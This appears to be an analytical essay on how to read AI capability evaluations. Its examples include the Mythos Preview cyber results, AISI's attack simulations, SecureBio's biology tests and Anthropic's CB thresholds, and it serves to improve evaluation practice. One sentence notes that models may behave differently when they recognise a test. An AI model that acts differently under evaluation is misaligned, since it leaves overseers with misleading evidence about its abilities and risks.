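Wiblin's best argument was that society has to prepare for what a model can do, regardless of how much it improves on the last one. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or small open models were nearly as good as Mythos Preview, then dangerous abilities were spreading faster than people thought. Critics who cited those models to show that Anthropic was exaggerating had therefore given readers another reason to worry. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that there is no danger, but it doesn't support Anthropic's claim of a leap.

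He also noted that Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. By his rough estimate, fixes had already increased to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla used Opus 4.6 with new software for directing the search. That makes it hard to separate Mythos Preview's contribution from the effects of better tools and more effort.

Anthropic stood to gain from making frightening claims, because such claims also advertise a powerful product. An honest company and an exaggerating one might have published much the same announcement, so readers couldn't tell from the announcement alone whether Anthropic was exaggerating. Anthropic gave away credits and gave up sales, which was some evidence that it was sincere, but a company might also do that for publicity. Independent tests were better evidence because their results would have been different if the claims had been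 false.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathised with people who read such warnings as marketing, noting that Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public after only two months. Anthropic had already said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had suitable safeguards. But on 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards yet. It released Fable less than three weeks later, so readers could reasonably ask what had changed.

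### Epoch AI's review

The most useful attempt to settle the argument was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so its April score was roughly what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

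The index depends partly on Anthropic's own work, so the review is less independent of the company than a reader might assume. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and, by its own account in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and AISI ran the fourth set independently.

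*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer a month earlier, estimating that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend in hacking, and no more than 2.6 months ahead even at the optimistic end of its range. That range is entirely below Epoch AI's. Both ranges mainly reflect statistical uncertainty about the chosen tests, but the choice of tests turned out to matter more. *How good is Mythos?* had warned that its analysis didn't include every source of uncertainty.

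People disagreed partly because they were discussing different versions of the same model. The name Mythos Preview referred to both an early checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) and the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. AISI tested a weaker version for its first report than for its later one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3. A reader who compared GPT-5.5 with AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview would have judged the two models equal.

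The two Mythos scores alone don't prove that the newer version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, they would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, and Epoch AI found a clear difference once it included other tests.

Some of the early comparisons also used benchmarks that were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum possible. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the tasks had descriptions too vague to solve, and suspected that the practical ceiling was below 95%. A test can't show much difference between two models that are both so close to its ceiling. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are much harder, and they showed a large gap.

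The argument also conflated finding flaws with exploiting them. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but Epoch AI found clear evidence only for exploiting. No unsaturated benchmark tested the ability to find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had disclosed. In April the number was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

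Those figures don't prove a leap in the model's ability, because they also reflect spending. An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities. The organisations would have got the same result with no improvement in the model if they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and each dollar had turned up as many vulnerabilities as before. Anthropic's credits had paid for a great deal of extra searching. Isolating the model's contribution would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

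The closest thing to such a test was a scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But this test may also be saturated, because if curl had hardly any flaws left, even a far better model would have found almost nothing.

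Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which problems mattered. Both save people time, so even a model that finds no more flaws than its predecessors can make a large difference.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was much more dismissive the same week. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Without them, the public evidence made it reasonable to doubt the company's claim but not to deny it flatly. He had taken the danger seriously in April, when Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a company should not decide alone how to handle a technology that finds thousands of exploitable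 flaws.

### Evidence since the launch

Later data have mostly supported Anthropic's claim that the flaws were real, but suggest that many were less serious than first rated. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The 89% agreement that Carlini and colleagues reported in April did not hold in this larger set. One likely reason is that Anthropic had sent its most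 severe findings for human review first, so the original 198 were not a random sample. Mythos Preview may still judge severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI thought, but its ratings are evidently too high.

Garrity also reported that the ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, as fixed. Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of the findings to the maintainers, because people have to check each one first, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 0.8% figure therefore reflects how fast people can check and repair software more than how well the model finds flaws, though a reader could easily take it to mean that more than 99% of the findings were worthless.

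Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine, because more findings in Anthropic's ledger had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed. But the 247 are better compared with all 2,736 entries in the ledger. They make up 9% of the total, about the share expected if 91.4% were genuine, though it could still rise because maintainers hadn't yet ruled on most entries. It is harder to answer Garrity's other complaint, that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as fixed, more than twice as many as its ledger did.

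None of this later evidence directly measures how many more flaws Mythos Preview finds than an older model on the same budget, so Epoch AI's conclusion on that question still stands.

### Expectations, experience and forecasts

In October 2026, Anthropic published a pair of surveys as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that they differed mainly in how far they expected progress to continue. Telling the public more about current results therefore might not close the gap.

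Personal experience doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement either. In a 2025 trial, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

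This trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. The sample was small, the confidence interval around the 19% slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, and the programmers knew their projects so well that they needed less help. They also used tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year and published its first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

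METR thought these estimates probably understated the benefit, because the tasks where AI helped most were more likely to be missing. Some programmers had refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The mismatch between felt and measured speed in the first trial may be the more lasting lesson, since it doesn't depend on whether today's tools save time.

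Specialists in biological risk also place a lot of weight on test results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 forecasters with strong records, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

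One benchmark result would have raised the median estimate fivefold, although the benchmark's written questions can't measure what a novice could do in a laboratory. The higher estimate may still have been reasonable, because a model that passes such a test probably has other abilities too, and the experts would have learned from the result that AI was progressing faster than expected. They also thought that safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back to about 0.4%, so a report that gave only the test score would leave out much of what determines the danger.

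### Why the causes are uncertain

Nobody measured what readers believed before and after they read about Mythos Preview. The recorded reactions come from columnists, bloggers and government officials, and people with strong opinions had more reason to write. Thousands of others may have read AISI's report and adjusted their views slightly without writing about it.

The order of events rules out some explanations for these reactions, but others are hard to separate. The bank meeting isn't evidence that officials ignored AISI's warnings about its simulation, because AISI had not yet published them. Newport may have doubted the danger because of the CyberGym scores, or he may have already distrusted AI companies and found the scores convincing for that reason. Anthropic's wording, the decision to withhold the model and the press coverage reached readers at about the same time, so no one can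 tell from the reactions which caused the most alarm.

The surveys have a similar problem. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than the public does, but they have a financial stake in its success, and many may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Any of these could explain the gap in expectations. METR's trial can show that AI caused the change in working time, because METR randomized when programmers could use it. The trial can't show why the programmers misjudged that change, because METR didn't randomize anything that might have affected their impressions.

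## Deciding what claim a result supports

An evaluator can prevent some misreadings by writing down, before she drafts the report, a sentence or two on what the results are meant to show. In the argument over Claude Mythos Preview, different people took the same few tests to be about small practice networks, ordinary browsers, banks or the power grid. A written claim makes clear which of these the evaluator means and lets her check whether the evidence supports it.

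METR (2026) specified what it was assessing in its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which opens with two questions. The first is whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic. The second is whether AI had already dramatically sped up that work while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions need different evidence. Testing the model on hard research tasks helps to forecast its effect, while finding out what has already happened takes evidence about how fast the company's work went and why. METR then listed what it had not tried to assess: whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and whether it had any particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended). Given these exclusions, the summary should not be reported as a finding that the model is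 safe.

The same method works for longer arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, each a full sentence, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". A reader who doubts one claim can see which part of the argument that doubt affects. One claim is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, an assumption most reports would leave unstated.

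In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) suggests checking a claim by asking what the experiment measured and what claims that supports. In her example, treated cells contain less of a certain protein than untreated cells. The treatment may stop cells from making the protein, or the cells may be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. The experiment measured only the amount of protein, so a claim about the cause needs another experiment.

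### From a test question to harm

The claims in a capability report form a sequence, from the result on a single test question to harm in the world. Each claim goes further than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

| Level of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | The model answered this question about a laboratory problem correctly | The model's answer and a reliable answer key |
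| Skill | The model can diagnose laboratory problems from a written description | Many new questions, in more than one format |
| Whole task, under test conditions | With the model's help, a person in a test laboratory can get a failed experiment to work | Complete attempts, from start to finish |
| Task in the world | People outside the test, with their own equipment, succeed with the model where they would otherwise fail | Trials with and without the model in realistic conditions, and records of real use |
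| Harm | The model makes an attack more likely or more damaging | Evidence about who would try, what else would stop them and how much damage they could do |

The last two claims are the hardest to support. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that the real-world risk from a model's measured uplift depends on hands-on laboratory skill, practical constraints and the difficulty of obtaining materials, all of which are hard to quantify. Records of real use can help a little. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A benchmark could not have shown that trained people were using a model for such work. But the report doesn't establish what those scientists intended, or whether Claude gave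 them anything they didn't already have.

An evaluator doesn't always have to establish the claims in order. If novices in a randomised trial complete a laboratory task with the model and fail without it, she can claim that the model helps novices with that task, whatever it scored on a question set. So a poor score on a question set doesn't rule out success at the whole task. The model may be bad only at that format, or its user may be able to supply what it lacks.

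### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Tests have names like "reasoning" or "virology capabilities", and readers tend to assume that a high score means the model has the ability in the name. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, and they say a test has construct validity if its scores accurately reflect that ability. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, which measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

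In a thesis written in 2025 and published in 2026, Kearns argues that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. He cites studies, the latest from 2025, in which small changes to the questions, such as rewording them or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed models' scores. An arithmetic test whose scores depend on the names in its questions partly measures something other than arithmetic. Kearns also cites a 2025 finding that companies' choices about which results to publish had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

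Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, then used the estimated capabilities to predict scores on tasks he had left out. The predictions were more accurate than those from an earlier method that ignored measurement error. This is a good test of construct validity, because an estimate of "reasoning" that predicts results on new reasoning tasks is probably measuring more than the quirks of the old ones. But the omitted tasks were also benchmark tasks, so his method can support claims about a model's skills but not about what anyone could do with it in a laboratory.

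He also suggests that using many flawed benchmarks should give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors average out. That works only for errors that differ between benchmarks. Suppose nine written biology tests each have a random error of about 6 points, and all nine overstate a model's practical ability by 10 points because none of them involves laboratory work. Averaging the nine cuts the random error to about 2 points (6 divided by the square root of 9), but the average still overstates the model's practical ability by 10 points.

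### Three tests of "troubleshooting"

Suppose a report claims that a model can troubleshoot biology experiments. The evidence might come from tests in which the model answers multiple-choice questions, looks for errors planted in protocols, or helps people whose experiments have failed. Batalis's two questions have different answers for each kind of test.

Batalis shows how multiple choice can help by asking her readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offering London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the open question will get the multiple-choice version right, if only because they know the other three cities are in Europe. Similarly, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score 70% on average (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). If it can always eliminate two wrong options, it needs to know only 40% of the answers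 to get the same average score (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50). Scientists working in a laboratory aren't given four possible explanations that include the correct one.

In a planted-error test, the evaluator takes a published protocol, inserts a mistake and asks the model to find it. This is closer to practical work, but Batalis points out that passing it is not direct evidence that the model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The mistake is always somewhere in the text, and a model that has read the original protocol may simply notice the difference.

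An experiment can fail even when the written protocol is correct. The cause may be a spoiled ingredient, a badly set instrument or clumsy technique, and the person asking for help may not mention it because they don't know it matters. A good helper has to ask for the missing facts, suggest a check that would distinguish the likely causes, and revise its diagnosis when the result comes in. To test this ability, an evaluator could give people experiments that fail for reasons she knows, let some of them use the model, and count how many in each group get the experiment to work.

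These abilities probably overlap, as Batalis concedes, and the general factor in benchmark scores is another reason to expect it. But we can't infer from the overlap how often a model would succeed at a real rescue.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made separate claims about knowledge and agent tasks when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release versions over a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio reported in its summary that the model exceeded "all expert human scores" on tests of knowledge, and that the model's performance on agent tasks was "strong albeit less conclusive".

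The knowledge results are strong. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about troubleshooting. No model SecureBio had previously tested, and no virologist who took the test, had scored higher. The model also scored 53.2% on 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge, for which it had to write its own answers, so its high scores can't be due only to picking from a list.

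(The claim about "all" experts has one exception, which appears in a figure caption. The model did not outperform one expert on the written-answer test, who had answered only two questions. This hardly affects the finding, but "all but one" would have been just as easy to write.)

The results on the agent tasks were less definite. One set of three tasks covered designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. The model beat the median expert but did not set a record on any of the three, and it sometimes lost points through simple mistakes such as wrongly indented code. On another set of nine tasks, which involved designing proteins with specialised software, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it "difficult to draw conclusions" from the remaining attempts.

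Even the refusals were ambiguous. On the planning task, the model began every run by declining, but then often researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. Scoring every refusal as a failure would have understated what the model could do, and excluding runs that contained a refusal would have left none to score.

SecureBio concludes that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This is a claim about real-world effects, and the evidence for it is thinner. Three specialists talked to the model for a total of about 22 hours, but nobody compared what experts could plan with and without it. SecureBio was careful to write that the model "may" help experienced people, and that it hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the refusals. The assessment shows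 that the model has expert-level knowledge, but not how much that knowledge would help an expert attacker.

### Why separate skills may not add up

SecureBio based its protein tasks on the stages of one workflow, but scored each task separately and gave the model prepared material for some of them. A reader who sees good scores at every stage may conclude that the model could carry out the whole workflow.

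Simple arithmetic shows why it might not. Suppose a project has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network does, and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and all of them have to succeed, the chance of finishing is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. To finish half the time, the model would have to succeed at about 97.9% of the steps. A difference of 3 percentage points per step, which would look minor in a table of scores, raises the chance of finishing from one in five to one in two.

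But steps are rarely independent. An agent that notices a mistake can often try again. If it notices every failure and can retry once with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises to about 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of finishing is about 43%.

So a great deal depends on who checks the work. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while other users tended to carry them forward. Some errors were serious, such as quantities off by a factor of ten or more. With the same model and the same error rate per step, an expert could therefore finish a project that would leave a novice stuck, or confidently wrong, halfway through.

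Errors can also compound. Evaluators who test each step separately usually give the model clean inputs. In a real project, the model has to work from its own earlier output, which may be slightly flawed even if it passed. If those flaws lowered its success rate from 95% to 90% on each of the last 16 of 32 steps, its chance of finishing would be about 8% (0.95¹⁶ × 0.90¹⁶).

Without independence, then, readers can infer very little about the whole task from the scores for separate steps. If each step succeeds in 95% of runs, the overall success rate could in principle be anywhere from 0%, if every run fails at some step, to 95%, if the same runs fail at every step. An attacker may also be able to skip a step or find another route. The only reliable way to learn how often a model completes a long task is to have it attempt the whole task, as AISI did with its simulated network.

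### Ruled in, ruled out and not ruled out

After testing a clearly defined claim, an evaluator may be able to rule a capability in or out. Sometimes the evidence fits both possibilities, and she concludes that the capability is not ruled out. Readers often take "not ruled out" to mean "ruled in", especially when the developer has acted as if the model had the capability.

In the best-known case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give the kind of weapons help that its policy associated with that level. According to a TIME article excerpted by Longterm Wiki, such safeguards suit a system that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic science background to obtain, produce or deploy weapons. When asked about making a virus like the one that causes COVID, Anthropic's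 chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

These safeguards are for models with a dangerous ability, but Anthropic also applied them when it couldn't tell whether a model had it. Their use on Opus 4 therefore doesn't show that Opus 4 has the ability, though a reader could easily infer that it does. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A reader can tell from the safeguards only that the company's estimate was at least 10%, whether it was 12% or 95%.

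Dismissing the precaution as a formality would also have been a mistake. According to TIME, Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in Anthropic's tests at advising novices on biological weapons. This was evidence of greater danger, but it didn't settle the question.

### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and has since emphasized the terms "rule in" and "rule out" less. Its system cards now give the evidence and an overall judgement about two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. "CB-2" concerns novel weapons.

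On CB-1, Anthropic's verdict is still essentially "not ruled out". Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold, and later that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. Some accounts have made the verdict sound stronger. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, puts CB-1 under the heading "Threshold Likely Crossed", which might be a fair guess from the evidence but isn't Anthropic's verdict. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic "states that the model meets" CB-1 in its card for the later Mythos 5, when Anthropic had written only that "we treat the model as having" it. The newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* covered the same card and did keep Anthropic's phrase "difficult to say".

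Anthropic's wording for Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, made the misreading easier. It wrote that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities, using "treat" for both a precaution and a finding. Anthropic was not sure that the model had CB-1 capabilities but was acting as if it did, whereas it had found weaknesses that it considered disqualifying for CB-2. Two sentences would have made the difference clear: "We cannot rule out that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities, so we are applying the safeguards for models that do. We judge that it does not have CB-2 capabilities."

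Anthropic may have little reason to settle the CB-1 question, because it applies the safeguards either way. It acknowledges that it spends less time on such questions once the safeguards are in place. That is sensible for the company, but an official preparing for equally capable models without safeguards still needs the answer.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 lacks the CB-2 capability, although the evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, because the model had weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. One exercise gave some evidence to the contrary. Five teams, only two of which had specialists in plant disease, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders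 couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This doesn't overturn Anthropic's conclusion, because the exercise involved written plans and no laboratory work, and the specialists still caught technical problems that the model missed.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the determination depended heavily on tests run by people. These tests are closer to the real task than a question set is, but they rely on a few people's judgement. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it a score of zero.

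The threshold has also changed. In April 2026, CB-2 meant the ability to "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By the time of Mythos 5.1, the threshold was whether the model could stand in for a scarce specialist. This wording was closer to the standard Anthropic had already been using, which was access to a world-leading expert. But the two "no" verdicts were still reached under different written definitions, so a report should print the definition next to the verdict.

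The most recent verdict is about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A verdict on what Mythos 5.2 can do therefore also applies to Fable 5.2, though users may not get the same help from both.

Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quoted some of the evidence. In a 16-hour planning exercise, most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is about 7.5 times as long. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 evidently saves a lot of time on planning,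 but the exercise gave no sign that the plans would work.

Mowshowitz complained that readers can't tell how much higher the number would have had to be to change the verdict. The complaint is fair, because if no result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, the exercise couldn't have been evidence for the conclusion Anthropic reached. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing down before the test which results would rule the capability in and which would rule it out, as the STREAM reporting standard calls for. Mowshowitz also doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, which is a reason to attach a date and a model version to any claim that a capability has been ruled out.

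### Whether careful claims understate danger

Someone worried about biological weapons might object that limiting claims this carefully makes the danger sound smaller than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but added that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader who remembered only that the model was below the threshold would miss the more alarming part. Nobody can ethically test the last claim in the chain, so an evaluator who waits for proof of harm would get it only after an attack.

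The objection is right about how people read, but vaguer or more dramatic claims wouldn't solve the problem. A careful evaluator should claim everything the evidence supports, including the alarming parts. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced attackers is both precise and frightening, and putting it before the verdict on the threshold would have made it harder to overlook. Another remedy, proposed in the LessWrong post, is to add warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model eases particular bottlenecks. An evaluator could then confirm a smaller capability instead of reporting only that the model had not reached the largest one.

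This only partly answers the objection, because a busy official may still take "we cannot rule it out" less seriously than "it can". The evaluator can reduce that risk by giving a probability and by recommending a precaution separately from the finding. For a hypothetical model, she might write: "Trained biologists planned the experiment twice as fast with the model. We could not determine whether it would help novices in a laboratory, but we think there is about a one-in-five chance that it would. Because the possible harm is so large, we recommend the stricter safeguards now."

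## Reporting test conditions and low results

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model breaks into a practice network, the evaluator knows it can break into that network. But a model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because the evaluator prompted it badly, left its safeguards on, stopped it too early or gave it a network that nobody could break into, and a table of scores doesn't show which.

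### Why a model may score low

| Possible cause | What the report should disclose | Test that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty environment | Known defects, and whether anyone has ever completed the task | Have an expert or a scripted solution complete it with the same tools |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how many tasks the model refused | Repeat the test on a version without safeguards |
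| Computing budget | The limit on each attempt, and how many attempts reached it | Raise the limit and see whether the score rises |
| Weak elicitation | Prompts, tools, number of tries and time spent improving them | Ask another team to try its own prompts and tools |
| Lack of ability | The results of all the checks above | See whether the model still fails once the other causes are gone |

The evaluator should check the environment first, because a better prompt or a bigger budget can't help if a task is impossible. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview, models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. A model with a raw score of 40% achieved about 62% of what was possible.

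Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, fails 8 and refuses 20. It has solved 30% of all the tasks and 60% of those it attempted, but neither figure measures its ability, since the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. It might have been able to solve anywhere from none to all of them, so the true figure is between 30% and 80%. An evaluator who can't test a version of the model without safeguards can at least report that range.

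Removing the safeguards can also lower a score. In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the extra training that removed its refusals also made it somewhat less capable. They recommend testing both versions, and the higher score is the better evidence of what the model can do.

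AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each of its short hacking tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models from different years, and it says plainly that this understates what the newest ones can do. It allows 40 times as many tokens in its simulated network attacks.

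Weak elicitation is the hardest cause of a low score to rule out, because there is always another prompt to try. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that techniques such as giving a model tools, or having it reason step by step, can each improve scores as much as making the model significantly larger. They want reports to describe these methods in detail, since readers learn very little from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning". Evaluators can give the most sensitive details, such as ways around safeguards, to a government institute instead of publishing them. It would also help to report whether the score was still rising in the last few days of work on the prompts, because if it was, more work would probably have raised it further.

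A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, so evaluators should report any signs that it did.

### The Cooling Tower result

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's Cooling Tower simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it. A reader could easily have concluded that the model was no danger to power stations or waterworks.

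But AISI added that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the simulated network, so its failure did "not necessarily show" that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An evaluator could test the industrial steps directly by starting the model just past the point where it got stuck.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Those attempts must have included the simulation's industrial steps, so the newer checkpoint was able to do them. Anyone who took the April failure as reassurance about industrial systems would have had to change their mind within weeks.

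Epoch AI calls the checkpoint in AISI's May report the "April" version, because Anthropic's partners received it on 7 April. AISI's April report was about the weaker early version, but AISI called it only "Mythos Preview". Following STREAM would have made this clearer, because it asks evaluators to state whether they tested the released version and, if not, to estimate how much the two versions differ.

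AISI also didn't report the average number of steps the models completed when it announced the Cooling Tower completions, though it did for its other simulation. Epoch AI therefore had to leave the result out of its index. Average progress is especially useful when most attempts fail, because it distinguishes a model that stops at the first step from one that nearly finishes.

### What zero successes can rule out

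Epoch AI reports that every other model succeeded in 0 out of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower. This result isn't conclusive, because a model with a modest chance of success can easily fail ten times in a row.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% one-sided confidence, set this probability to 5%. For ten attempts:

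(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 26%. For larger numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. After 30 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, and after 300 failures, about 1%.

A low success rate can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a test of ten attempts has a 60% chance of missing the ability. But an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

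The two Cooling Tower results for Mythos Preview are also weaker evidence of a difference between the versions than they seem. If the versions were equally good and the three successes fell at random among their 20 combined attempts, the newer version would get all three about 11% of the time. The evidence that the newer version was better comes mainly from other tests.

The 3/*n* rule fails if the attempts aren't independent. If a broken server stopped all 300 attempts, the evaluator would have learned nothing about the model. The rule also applies only to the task she tested, so 300 failures on one network don't put a 1% limit on the success rate against another. She should report the total number of attempts, where they stopped, and how many different tasks they covered.

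### Lower and upper bounds

Capability tests usually give a lower bound on what a model can do. A success shows that the ability exists under the test's conditions, and a later user may have a larger budget or better prompts than the evaluator. AISI worded this correctly in April, when it called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks. The bound applies only to targets like those tested, so it does not guarantee even occasional success against a well-defended bank.

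To rule out a capability, an evaluator needs an upper bound on what the model can do. One way to support such a bound, described by McCaslin and colleagues, is to use a test much easier than the real task. In their example, the evaluator registers a prediction before testing the model on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. The prediction is that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, will be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A model that can't beat novices at picking answers from a list is unlikely to give expert advice on a real experiment. But a score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has this ability, because the questions are much easier than real troubleshooting.

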